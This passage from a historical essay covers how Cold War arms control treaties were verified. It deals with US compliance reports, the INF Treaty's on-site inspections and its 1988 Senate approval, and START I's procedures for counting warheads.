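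It is harder to show that the reports won over individual senators. Reagan was difficult to dismiss as naive when he said that a treaty was safe, because he had spent years publicly accusing Moscow of cheating, but he was known for distrusting Moscow long before 1984. On balance, the reports made approval easier by turning general distrust of Moscow into specific complaints, some of which better verification or a Soviet retreat could settle.

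### The report after the Soviet Union

Congress passed a law in 1985 making the report on Soviet compliance annual, and repealed it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. The current statute, printed in GovInfo's *Title 22*, is broader. It requires the president to report by 15 April each year on how well other countries and the United States are keeping their arms control commitments. For each problem, the report must assess the damage to American security and recommend what to do. If the president misses the deadline, the director of national intelligence must send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June. The required recommendations are some of what Ranger wanted, but the law imposes no penalties.

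Critics still disagree about whether the reports are too timid or too harsh. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and asked for clearer findings. In 2020, the Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that officials were assigning blame with little evidence.

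The April 2025 edition of the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) keeps a version of the old grades. Officials use "violation" when they have decided that a state broke a binding agreement and "compliance concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. They found that Russia was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had only concerns about China. They knew of Chinese military research on toxins and could not tell whether China had ever eliminated the germ-weapons programme they believed it once had.

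The same edition describes the kind of measured response that Ranger had found lacking in the 1980s. After Russia stopped carrying out parts of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States withheld its data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It stayed within the treaty's limits, however, and offered to reverse these steps if Russia complied. Russia did not comply, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

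That month Washington also took a harder line on Chinese nuclear testing. The State Department had expressed only "concerns" about it in 2019 and again in April 2025. On 6 February 2026 an American official told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* described as the first direct accusation of its kind. Officials then cited as evidence a magnitude 2.75 tremor on 22 June 2020, which a station in Kazakhstan had traced to China's main test site. A State Department official said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, but independent experts did not immediately agree, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

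## What could Soviet inspectors see in the United States under the INF Treaty?

In March 1987 American negotiators proposed letting each side inspect the other's missile sites at "any time and place". The Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that published papers from both governments. In April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz even more inspection than Washington was prepared for. American officials now had to consider what would happen if Soviet officers could choose which American buildings to enter.

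### Washington withdraws its demand

In early August the plans under discussion in Washington still included challenge inspections on two hours' notice. Each country would also have hosted six resident teams of 100 inspectors, with access to any plant that might be making banned weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987), Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, said American intelligence agencies were divided over the two-hour inspections and that some wanted exemptions. Some allies also had doubts.

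Later that month Reagan approved a much narrower proposal. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy had demanded a ban on challenge inspections wherever the Soviets might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany did not want Soviet teams near their own sensitive bases. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* called this opposition the main reason for the change. A Pentagon official told Time magazine that the thought of Soviets walking around a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

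In public, the administration gave a different reason. The worldwide ban Moscow had agreed to in July would require it to close the factories and bases that supported the missiles, making a secret force harder to maintain. The argument was reasonable, but it did not cover any missiles the Soviets had already hidden. Carlucci had admitted in early August that "we don't know how many hidden missiles" there might be.

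Conservatives outside the administration complained angrily that there would be too little inspection. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation told Time that the new terms did "not guarantee that the Soviets won't cheat". Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican from Utah, predicted an outcry for stronger verification.

The people who objected to Soviet access were mostly officials with secrets to protect, and they worried about spying. Keeping foreigners out of secret places is related to sovereignty, but none of these officials complained that a treaty was overriding American law or American voters.

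### Only the places on the list

Under the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, inspectors could visit only bases and facilities that the other government had listed, apart from the two factory posts described below. The treaty did not allow challenge inspections of suspected sites. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie said in *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave about a year after he began running the American inspections, that this was not an "anyplace, anytime" regime. Wolfgang Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* overstates the inspectors' access when it describes the short-notice visits as "anytime, anywhere".

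The list came from a data exchange. Each government declared the number, locations and dimensions of its missiles and launchers as of 1 November 1987, and supplied photographs and a diagram of each site. It had to update the figures when the treaty took effect and every six months afterwards, and to report each missile movement within 48 hours of its completion. Inspections were limited to the area inside the boundary shown on the site's diagram.

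After corrections, the list had 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. Twelve of the American sites were in Western Europe, so only 19 were in the United States. Both countries kept their missile production plants closed to ordinary inspections. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988) explains that this was "at the insistence of the United States", for reasons of national security.

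The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection:

| Inspection | Purpose | Period | Minimum notice before landing | Largest team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared figures | July and August 1988 | 16 hours | 10 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | Until June 1991 | 72 hours | 20 |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site had ended its missile work | Within 60 days of the scheduled closure | 16 hours | 10 |
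| Short-notice | Recheck open or closed sites | August 1988 to May 2001 | 16 hours | 10 |
| Portal monitoring | Check what left one factory in each country | Up to 13 years | None, as inspectors lived there | 30 |

Each side had to send inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles at the elimination sites. Most other inspections were optional. Each side could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. It could hold no more than half of a year's short-notice inspections in any one of the European countries that hosted the missiles.

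### The On-Site Inspection Agency

In January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create the On-Site Inspection Agency, which would inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors around American ones. Joseph Harahan's official history of the agency, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, reports that early plans called for up to 400 people and a budget of more than $120 million a year. The first director was Lajoie, a Russian-speaking Army officer who had served as an attaché in Moscow.

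The institutions with the most to fear from Soviet visitors had a large part in handling them. Some officials at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted a larger role in carrying out the treaty, but the planners chose the Pentagon, mainly because it had the people and the money. They also took account of the military chiefs' concern about Soviet inspectors on their bases. The FBI director picked Lajoie's deputy for counterintelligence.

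While the Senate was still considering the treaty, the agency rehearsed inspections at all 31 American sites. Two of Lajoie's colonels wanted to postpone the exercises because they were short of people, but he insisted on starting on 7 April. American teams played the Soviet inspectors, spoke Russian and usually inspected each site twice. Robert Yablonski, an Air Force officer who took part, thought the exercises were among the wisest things the agency did. They let the agency make its mistakes before the real inspectors came, and they taught people at the bases what to expect.

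### A visit to Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in the Utah desert, had once been a test range for American ground-launched cruise missiles. According to Richter, the Soviets began their close-out inspections there on 3 July 1988. After that, they could return on short notice, without giving a reason, as long as they had visits left in that year's quota.

Suppose that they did so in 1989. Under the rules that the White House sent to the Senate, the visit would go like this:

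1. At least 16 hours before landing, Moscow sends a message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a permanent communications link between the two governments. It gives the airport, the arrival time and the names of the inspectors and aircrew, but not the site.
2. Up to ten inspectors land at Travis Air Force Base, near San Francisco. American escorts meet the plane and examine the equipment. They lock up anything that could serve another purpose until the team leaves.
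3. Between 4 and 24 hours after the scheduled arrival, the team leader names Dugway. Within an hour the Americans must stop any treaty-limited missile, launcher or support equipment from leaving the site. They must get the team there within nine hours.
4. After up to an hour of preliminaries, the inspectors have 24 hours to look around. The escorts can agree to eight more.
5. Within two hours of finishing, the team leader hands over a report in English and Russian. It includes the number of treaty items seen, any measurements, the photographs and the site diagram. The Americans can add written comments, and one of the escorts signs the report with the team leader.
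6. The team goes back to Travis and leaves the country within 24 hours.

At Dugway the inspectors could go anywhere inside the boundary on the diagram, but they could enter a building, or look inside a vehicle or container, only if it was big enough to hold an American missile, stage, launcher or piece of support equipment covered by the treaty. They could not inspect a room further if the Americans satisfied them that no such missile, stage or launcher could get into it, and they had to stop at the doorway if they could see from there that the room held none. The team could also patrol the boundary, post people at the exits and check any large vehicle before it left.

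At a closed site such as Dugway, the Americans could keep a large object covered if it was secret for reasons unrelated to the treaty, but they had to show that it was not a banned missile or launcher. They might do this by lifting part of the cover, or by measuring or weighing the object. Once the inspectors were satisfied, they had no right to see more. This was an early form of what later agreements called managed access, in which the host protects a secret but still has to show inspectors that it is complying.

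Whenever Soviet inspectors wanted a photograph, an American took it with the Soviet team's instant camera, and each side kept a print. At a closed site, Americans also took all the measurements, at the inspectors' request. At a base that still had missiles, the inspectors could use their own measuring tapes and scales. They could also hold radiation detectors against the canisters of missiles that the treaty did not cover. Someone from each side had to certify every measurement.

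If something remained unclear, the inspectors could ask for an explanation and then for a photograph, and they could record an unanswered question in the report. Richter points out that neither the inspectors nor the escorts had the authority to judge compliance, which was a matter for the two governments.

### Living at the factory gates

The permanent posts at Votkinsk and Magna were more intrusive than any visit. Washington got its resident inspectors back after the Soviets declared, late in the negotiations, that they would keep assembling the SS-25 at Votkinsk. Lajoie said the SS-25's second stage was within six inches of being identical to that of the banned SS-20.

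The Americans could not enter the Votkinsk plant, but they watched its single main gate, with one road and one railway line, through which every large shipment had to pass. They also had sensors at up to two smaller exits. Sensors in the ground set off an alarm when a vehicle left, and an infrared device compared its outline with that of an SS-20. The inspectors measured the missile canisters, and eight times a year they could have one opened and look inside.

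The American post in Utah was there mainly for the sake of reciprocity. The United States was not assembling any missile that resembled a banned one, so the treaty gave the Soviets the right to watch a plant that had stopped making Pershing II rocket motors. The Hercules company still made other rocket motors in the same complex. The Americans put a double fence around the old Pershing section so that the Soviets could monitor that part alone. (Hercules was a private company, so the arrangement also raised questions about searches under the Fourth Amendment.)

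At Magna, Soviet inspectors could weigh and measure departing vehicles, but they could look inside only those large and heavy enough to carry a Pershing II or its longest stage. They installed road and rail scales but, unlike the Americans at Votkinsk, no imaging system. The Americans had a much better view. They were examining a long-range missile that the Soviet Union was still producing, while the Soviets were checking that an American production line stayed closed.

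The inspectors lived at Magna at Soviet expense. In their free time, they could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant with their escorts' permission, and an escort could go with them. The police could not arrest them or enter their living quarters, and their papers had the same protection as a diplomat's. But Lajoie described their privileges as somewhat weaker than a diplomat's, because Americans could search their baggage.

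The United States also had some control over which Soviet inspectors came. It had 20 days to reject, for any reason, anyone on the list for Magna. It had less freedom to reject other inspectors, but it could remove anyone who had broken the inspection rules, committed a crime in the United States or been expelled from the country.

### What the inspections achieved

Five ten-person Soviet teams landed at Travis on 1 July 1988, the first day the treaty allowed, to begin baseline inspections. By the end of August the Soviets had made 31 baseline inspections, and American teams had inspected the sites on the much longer Soviet list. Richter concludes that the results generally confirmed the figures the two governments had exchanged.

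That summer a Soviet team also inspected a Martin Marietta plant at Middle River, Maryland. A year earlier the prospect of Soviets in one of the company's missile facilities had alarmed the Pentagon. But this plant had made launchers for the old Pershing IA, and the American government had chosen to declare it, so the visit was much less risky than a surprise inspection of a working missile factory.

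By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Richter counts more than 400 American inspections and 230 Soviet ones by then. The two countries also closed 161 bases and facilities. Short-notice inspections continued until 31 May 2001 to check that neither country had gone back to using the closed sites.

The inspections led to some arguments. The Soviets said at first that the SS-20 was too unstable outside its canister to be measured. The Americans pressed them, and the Soviets eventually removed a missile, separated its two stages and let the inspectors measure and weigh both with American equipment.

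The most serious dispute was over CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that the Americans brought to Votkinsk to see inside the missile canisters. The treaty permitted X-ray equipment, but each side had to approve what the other installed. In February 1989 the Soviets raised concerns about radiation safety, the storage of images on magnetic tape and the procedures for joint operation. In March they refused to let the Americans scan three rail cars carrying missile stages, saying that the two sides had not yet agreed that CargoScan was ready. The inspectors could examine the cars only by eye and by hand.

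Secretary of State James Baker complained to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, the Soviets accepted the machine and the Americans agreed to technical and operating changes that did not alter the treaty. In December the two governments signed a detailed agreement on which sensors and other equipment inspectors could use. According to Richter, the portal inspections had no further problems. The quarrel ended quickly partly because both governments wanted the treaty to work, so it is weak evidence of how the same rules would have worked between governments that did not.

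### What kept the cost to sovereignty low

Several features of the treaty limited what the United States gave up by letting Soviet inspectors in:

- The Soviets accepted the same kinds of inspection, and they had about four times as many sites to open.
- The American government declared its own sites, and it knew before ratification which places the Soviets could visit.
- Inspectors were looking for large objects with known dimensions. They had no general right to study American technology, read files or question staff about other work.
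- American escorts met the inspectors at the plane, took them to the site and stayed with them. At Magna, Lajoie had about as many Americans as there were Soviets.
- The right to inspect ended after thirteen years, although the ban on the missiles had no end date.
- The inspectors worked for the Soviet government, and no independent inspectorate could choose sites or rule on violations.

The treaty limited Soviet inspectors to listed sites and a narrow purpose, and required escorts to accompany them. These limits mainly protected secrets, as the intelligence agencies had asked in 1987. A defender of national sovereignty such as John Fonte would care more that there was no independent inspectorate.

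These protections also made the inspections less useful for catching cheating. Because the rules were reciprocal, Americans could not enter an unlisted Soviet building either, even if they suspected it held missiles. Lajoie said that he could report "with great certitude" what was happening at the declared sites, but he considered satellites and other national technical means far more important because they covered the whole of the Soviet Union. Hackett's complaint was therefore fair. In return for keeping Soviet inspectors out of its most secret places, Washington had to rely mainly on its own intelligence to find any missiles that Moscow had left off the list.

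## Why did the Senate approve the INF Treaty over conservative objections?

The Senate approved the INF Treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Six months earlier, the treaty had looked much less popular on the right. Four days before Reagan signed it, conservative activists announced an "Anti-Appeasement Alliance" to fight it. Howard Phillips, who ran the Conservative Caucus, a lobbying group, said Reagan had become "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda". The fund-raiser Richard Viguerie accused him of changing sides. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty*, Vice President George Bush was then the only Republican candidate for president who backed the treaty.

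### What the critics objected to

The most common objection was that the Soviets would cheat. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, called the treaty "an engraved invitation to cheat", according to The Press' *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin* (1988). He claimed that Moscow was already hiding 165 to 300 SS-20 missiles.

Helms had some official support for this. The Soviets had declared 650 SS-20s. The CIA and the State Department had expected slightly fewer and then raised their estimate to 700, but the Defense Intelligence Agency thought there were at least 1,000. These figures come from press cuttings in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). In one, an unnamed official says the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency came under pressure to lower his agency's estimate and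 refused.

In 1987, Dewey of the Heritage Foundation had called for a "prompt, unhindered right of access to any facility" that Americans suspected of making banned missiles. The treaty gave them far less access than that.

Helms also complained that the treaty destroyed missiles but let each side keep the warheads, which he said could end up on new weapons aimed at the United States. Time reported that he called the treaty a "trigger for nuclear holocaust" and commented that he would try any tactic, "including sounding like a liberal". This complaint got a lot of publicity, but it came mainly from Helms.

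More people worried that the treaty would weaken the defence of Europe. It would remove the Pershing II missile, which could hit Soviet territory within minutes, but leave the Warsaw Pact's larger armies in place. General Bernard Rogers, who had recently retired as NATO's military commander, said the treaty gave him "gas pains". Senator Larry Pressler, a South Dakota Republican, wanted the two sides' conventional forces in Europe to be equal before the treaty took effect.

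Other critics, and some supporters, objected that the treaty set no penalty for violations. Robert Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted the United States to suspend its obligations or "take some proportionate response" if the Soviets cheated.

One newspaper column in the CIA file, "The Case Against the INF Agreement", gives a rough idea of how common each objection was. Of its eleven objections, five are about the defence of Europe, three are about Soviet violations or the difficulty of detecting them, and one is about the lack of any plan to enforce the treaty. The other two are that Soviet SS-25s could hit the same targets as the banned SS-20s, and that the treaty would encourage a new détente. The column does not object to Soviet inspectors in America, and it lists on-site inspection among the treaty's benefits.

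### How the administration answered

Reagan's slogan, the Russian proverb "trust but verify", was the theme of his speech at the signing, according to a member of the American negotiating team writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2012). The slogan suited the public mood because Reagan was telling Americans that they did not have to trust the Soviet Union to keep its word. In a 1986 poll that Dewey cites, 65 percent of Americans did not trust it to do so.

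Thomas Halsted, an arms control official under Carter, thought Reagan had partly created the demand for inspections that he was now meeting. Halsted argues in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that years of complaints about unverifiable treaties had persuaded the public that inspectors were essential, so the INF Treaty had to include them for political reasons. He considered inspection oversold, because if inspectors found nothing, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence. He was more reassured that the Soviets had no motive to cheat, since they could openly build SS-25s to cover the same targets. Critics argued that this option made the ban pointless.

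In more detailed arguments, officials did not claim that inspectors would find everything. Paul Nitze, who had fought SALT II and was now Reagan's adviser on arms control, told the National Press Club in December 1987 that the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviets had no hidden missiles. He said that only inspections "anytime, anywhere", with no right of refusal, would offer any hope of that, and that giving Soviet inspectors the same right in America was against American interests. But he argued that a hidden force would soon lose its value, because the Soviets could not test the missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without American intelligence noticing.

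William Webster, the director of Central Intelligence, confirmed in a letter that the secret data behind Helms's charge was substantively accurate, but wrote that the data was not enough to judge whether the United States could monitor the treaty as a whole. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's hard-line former defence secretary, supported the treaty, though he told Helms that he didn't know whether the Soviets had hidden missiles and that nobody had claimed verification was perfect.

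Nitze said that verification was "effective" if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Carter's officials had defined "adequate" verification in almost the same way, and conservatives had attacked them for it. Unlike Carter's officials, Nitze could point to a total ban and inspectors on the ground, but he was still asking senators to accept that some cheating might go undetected.

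Military leaders helped make the treaty acceptable. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that it was "militarily sufficient and adequately verifiable". General John Galvin, who had replaced Rogers at NATO, said he could still carry out his mission, and five former defence secretaries endorsed the treaty with varying reservations. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a prominent conservative who had been Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, doubted parts of it but thought that rejecting it at that stage would make Europeans fear that the United States had become ungovernable.

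The administration had also been courting senators for years. The negotiators kept in touch with a core group who followed the subject, and congressional observers received briefings in Geneva. According to a letter Reagan later sent the Senate, after the signing officials testified at more than 70 hearings, answered over 1,300 written questions and opened 31 volumes of negotiating records (Reagan Library (1988)).

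### What the failed amendments sought

Few senators expected to defeat the treaty outright. Opponents mainly tried to amend it instead, because a simple majority could add an amendment that would send the negotiators back to Geneva. The table below lists the main proposals that failed on a recorded vote, using counts from Voteview (1988), a database of congressional votes, and the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. The Senate killed most of them by voting to "table" them, which avoids a direct vote on the proposal, so the "for" column includes senators who voted against tabling.

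| Sponsor | What the proposal would have done | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helms | Declare the treaty invalid because no Soviet government official had signed it | 6 | 91 |
| Steve Symms (R, Idaho) | Delay the treaty until the president certified that Moscow was keeping earlier agreements (at least four separate votes) | 8 to 11 | 85 to 89 |
| Gordon Humphrey (R, New Hampshire) | Delay it until NATO had supplies for 15 days of conventional defence | 8 | 73 |
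| Humphrey | Delay it until both countries had ratified a treaty cutting strategic arms | 5 | 81 |
| Helms | Delay ratification until the president certified the Soviet SS-20 figures | 13 | 81 |
| Malcolm Wallop (R, Wyoming) | Close a possible loophole on missile stages | 26 | 68 |
| Helms | Allow withdrawal if the other side gave false data | 9 | 89 |
| Ernest Hollings (D, South Carolina) | Exempt cruise missiles with conventional warheads | 28 | 69 |

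Some of these were plainly attempts to obstruct. Helms objected to the signature on the grounds that Gorbachev led the Communist Party and not the government. According to Voteview, one of Symms's conditions was Soviet compliance with SALT II, a treaty conservatives had fought.

Wallop had a better case. The treaty let the Soviets keep making one SS-25 stage that looked like an SS-20 stage, as long as the two were not interchangeable. They could not make any other stage "similar to, but not interchangeable with" a banned one, in the words of the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988). Read literally, this ban did not cover another stage that was interchangeable, which would be worse. Wallop's amendment covered both kinds of stage.

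Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had raised what seems to be the same problem. The negotiators went back to the Soviets and settled it in a long session, which left the Soviets "puzzled but intensely irritated", according to The Foreign Service Journal. It was one of several verification questions that delayed the final debate in May. Senators who wanted tighter terms could therefore get some of them without amending the treaty, so they had less reason to vote with Wallop.

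After eight days of debate the text had not changed. "I would admit that I am licked," Helms said.

### Who decides what a treaty means?

The most serious fight was between senators who all supported the INF Treaty. It began with the ABM Treaty of 1972, which banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based in space. In 1983 Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative to develop such defences. In October 1985 his administration announced that the ban on development and testing covered only the kinds of technology that existed in 1972. On this reading, the United States could test newer devices, such as lasers, in space but not deploy them.

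Most of the senior Americans who had negotiated the treaty, with the exception of Nitze, said this was wrong. Senators were more alarmed by the legal argument that followed. In March 1987 Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, told them that they consented to the treaty that had been made, "irrespective of the explanations" they had received. Joe Biden, who was chairing the hearing, called this "absolutely staggering", according to Koplow (1989), in *Constitutional Bait and Switch*. Sofaer later said that he had meant only America's obligations to other countries. But the administration still held that what officials had told the Senate bound a president only if the officials had clearly intended it and the Senate had generally understood and relied on it.

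If that was right, the Senate could not rely on anything officials said about the INF Treaty. Nunn pointed out that the Senate would then have to write every important answer into its resolution of approval, and that treaties loaded with so many conditions "would sink under their own weight". Secretary of State George Shultz promised that the administration would keep to its testimony, but would not say that the testimony bound later presidents.

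Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee therefore drafted the Biden Condition, which required the United States to interpret the treaty according to "the common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate approved it. That understanding was based partly on officials' testimony. A president could adopt a different reading only if the Senate consented to a new treaty or protocol, or Congress passed a law. The Senate adopted the condition on 26 May by 72 votes to 27, with 20 Republicans in favour.

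Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, tried twice to soften it and lost both votes, 67 to 30 and 64 to 33. Pete Wilson, a California Republican, proposed that no interpretation should bind the United States unless it bound the Soviet Union equally. Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, complained of "Mickey Mouse amendments" and hinted that he might hold up the final vote. Wilson called this "a temper tantrum" (Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*).

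Reagan ratified the treaty and then rejected the condition. In his letter of 10 June he objected that a treaty might have "one meaning under international law and another under domestic law", and that the Senate could not change the president's constitutional powers by attaching a condition. He added that he did not intend to reinterpret the INF Treaty. Byrd replied that Reagan had accepted the condition by ratifying. Koplow calls the result an impasse.

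Both sides were arguing about how Americans should divide power among themselves, so the dispute is weak evidence of how they viewed foreign authority. Sovereigntists such as John Bolton would later praise the requirement for Senate consent as a safeguard against bad treaties, but in 1988 its defenders were mostly Democrats, while a conservative president appealed to international law. The practical stake was missile defence, which probably explains who took which side better than any theory of the Constitution does.

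### The vote

Reagan was due to meet Gorbachev in Moscow at the end of May, and both parties' leaders wanted him to arrive with the Senate's approval. Republicans who were slowing the debate came under pressure because further delay would embarrass their own president. It was also an election year, so Republicans could present the treaty as proof that military strength had worked, and Democrats did not want to be seen blocking it. The House, which has no formal role in approving treaties, had already endorsed it by 393 to 7 (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988)).

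Only four Republicans (Helms, Humphrey, Symms and Wallop) and one Democrat (Hollings) voted against the treaty. Even optimistic supporters had expected about ten votes against it. Republicans held 46 seats and two senators did not vote, so at least 40 Republicans voted for it. Dole, who had quarrelled with Reagan about the treaty in December, now called it "really America's treaty".

### Where was the sovereignty objection?

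None of the proposals in the table would have kept Soviet inspectors out of the United States, though a senator may have complained about them in passing. Conservatives knew how to object to foreign authority over the United States. The Heritage Foundation's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* (1988) notes that the Senate approved the Genocide Convention in 1986 only after exempting the country from the World Court's jurisdiction in disputes under it. Helms was among the senators behind those terms, but when he led the opposition to the INF Treaty two years later, his main arguments were about cheating and warheads. One likely reason is that the INF Treaty gave no court jurisdiction over disputes.

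The treaty's design had also removed much of what a nationalist might have attacked. Before the Senate saw the text, Washington had dropped its demand for the right to inspect any site. Reagan told the Senate that the inspection rules protected forces outside the treaty and "other sensitive intelligence and defense facilities". Helms wanted the warheads destroyed, but the United States had insisted on keeping them, partly to keep Soviet inspectors away from secret technology.

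There is much less evidence that senators saw a loss of sovereignty and accepted it for the treaty's benefits. Nitze came closest to weighing such a loss in public, and he concluded that unlimited Soviet access would be too much to concede. The debate therefore shows that conservatives could accept limited, reciprocal inspections by a rival government without treating them as a threat to self-government, but not that they would have accepted inspections they did see as a threat.

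Neither of Utah's senators, Orrin Hatch and Jake Garn, was among the five who voted no, even though the Soviet inspectors would live in their state and Garn had attacked SALT II as unverifiable. When a Soviet team reached Salt Lake City that summer, schoolchildren met it with balloons and "Welcome Soviets" banners, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Super-Power weapons verification begins*.

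## How did START I widen inspection and survive the Soviet breakup?

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was harder to check than the INF Treaty's total ban because it left each side with thousands of long-range nuclear weapons. An American analyst who spotted a Soviet missile in its silo could not tell whether Moscow was complying without also knowing how many other missiles the Soviets had and how many warheads each one carried. Neither government would let the other examine its warheads.

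### What the treaty limited

Reagan proposed the negotiations in 1982, and George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Each side had seven years to come down to these limits:

- 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on missiles
- 1,540 warheads on 154 "heavy" land-based missiles
- 1,100 warheads on mobile land-based missiles
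- 3,600 metric tons of throw-weight, the total payload that a side's missiles could carry

Only the Soviets had heavy missiles. START I cut them by half, from 308 to 154, according to *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification* (Thomson, 1992), a report for Los Alamos National Laboratory. The cut partly answered Paul Nitze's charge that SALT II was unequal.

The figure of 6,000 was partly a convention. The two governments assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, such as ten for the heavy SS-18, and multiplied by the number of missiles. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as only one warhead however many bombs it could carry, so either side's real arsenal could be larger than 6,000.

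### Data, test tapes and inspectors

The two governments first exchanged figures on the numbers, types and locations of their weapons as of September 1990. They had to update these figures when the treaty took effect and regularly after that. They also had to notify each other of events such as missile tests and movements, and Thomson counts 82 kinds of required notification.

The rules on telemetry from missile tests were much stricter than in SALT II. Each side had to broadcast the data unencrypted, with a few exceptions, and then hand over the tapes and the information needed to read them. American analysts could use the data to count how many times a missile released a warhead or simulated releasing one. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) credits the telemetry rules with much of the government's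 confidence in the number of warheads it assigned to each type of missile.

Inspectors also had more to do than under the INF Treaty. The official *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* describes twelve kinds of inspection, as well as permanent monitoring at factory gates. These were the most important:

| Inspection | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
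| Baseline data | Check the first set of figures | One 120-day period after the treaty took effect |
| Data update | Check later figures | 15 a year, including suspect-site visits |
| Suspect-site | Check that a listed plant was not secretly assembling mobile missiles | Part of the same 15 |
| Reentry vehicle | Check that a missile did not carry too many warheads | 10 a year |
| Formerly declared facility | Check that a closed site had stayed closed | 3 a year |
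| Post-exercise dispersal | Check that mobile missiles had returned to base | Up to 40 percent of the bases involved |
| Continuous monitoring | Count mobile missiles leaving a plant | Permanent |

START I's yearly quotas added up to 28 visits, compared with at most 20 short-notice visits a year under the INF Treaty. The negotiators copied the inspectors' legal immunities from that treaty almost word for word. Each side could list up to 400 inspectors and 300 factory monitors. The American negotiators wanted a limit partly because the FBI had to check the background of every Soviet on the list.

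The new rules also allowed inspections at sites that the INF Treaty had not covered. Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency told reporters that, until a couple of years earlier, even a visit by the American Army or Air Force to a Navy submarine base had been "anathema". Russian, Belarusian, Kazakh and Ukrainian inspectors would now visit those bases.

START I let Americans watch the gates of a missile plant at Pavlograd, in Ukraine. In return, the Soviets could watch the Thiokol plant at Promontory, Utah, which assembled the first stage of the Peacekeeper missile. The Peacekeeper was based in silos, but the two sides agreed to treat it as a mobile missile for this purpose.

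### Counting warheads under covers

A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. Several sit together in the missile's front section, under a shroud. Inspectors had to count them without learning anything useful about their design, and the procedure takes up five pages of the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*.

Suppose that a Russian team picks a silo in Wyoming with a Minuteman III missile, which counts as three warheads. The visit might go like this:

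1. Once the team has named the silo, the Americans may not take any reentry vehicle out of the front section until the inspection is over.
2. At the silo, the escorts show the inspectors where to stand, normally within 50 metres. The inspectors must be able to see the rim of the silo and anything that enters or leaves the area.
3. The Americans decide when to open the silo door, and the inspectors may watch. If a vehicle or container comes or goes, the escorts have to show that it holds no reentry vehicles.
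4. The crew detaches the front section and lifts it into a van, which the inspectors have already looked inside. Two of them may look down the silo for up to a minute to confirm that the whole front section has come off.
5. The inspectors follow the van to a building and keep it in sight all the way. They search the room for other reentry vehicles and then watch the exits or seal them.
6. The Americans, working out of sight if they wish, take off the shroud and put covers over the reentry vehicles and other equipment. The inspectors may look at the covers beforehand and measure any hard ones.
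7. The inspectors then have up to 15 minutes to look at the covered front section from no more than five metres away. They should see no more than three covered reentry vehicles. If there is a fourth object and the escorts say it is something else, the Americans have to prove it to the inspectors' satisfaction.
8. Before the shroud goes back on, the inspectors may check under it and around the room for anything that the Americans have moved.

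The covers hid the shape and surface of each reentry vehicle but still let inspectors count the vehicles. This was a more exact form of managed access than the INF rules provided. The inspectors had agreed in advance to see only covered objects, and both sides had worked out how to make the count reliable despite the covers.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, START I inspectors could confirm only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type, whereas the later New START treaty let inspectors verify the actual number.

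Ten inspections a year could also cover only a small sample of the missiles. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads and the inspectors chose at random, ten inspections would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. After two years the chance would rise to about 88 percent. That might deter a government from overloading a large part of its force, but inspectors would be much less likely to catch a few overloaded missiles.

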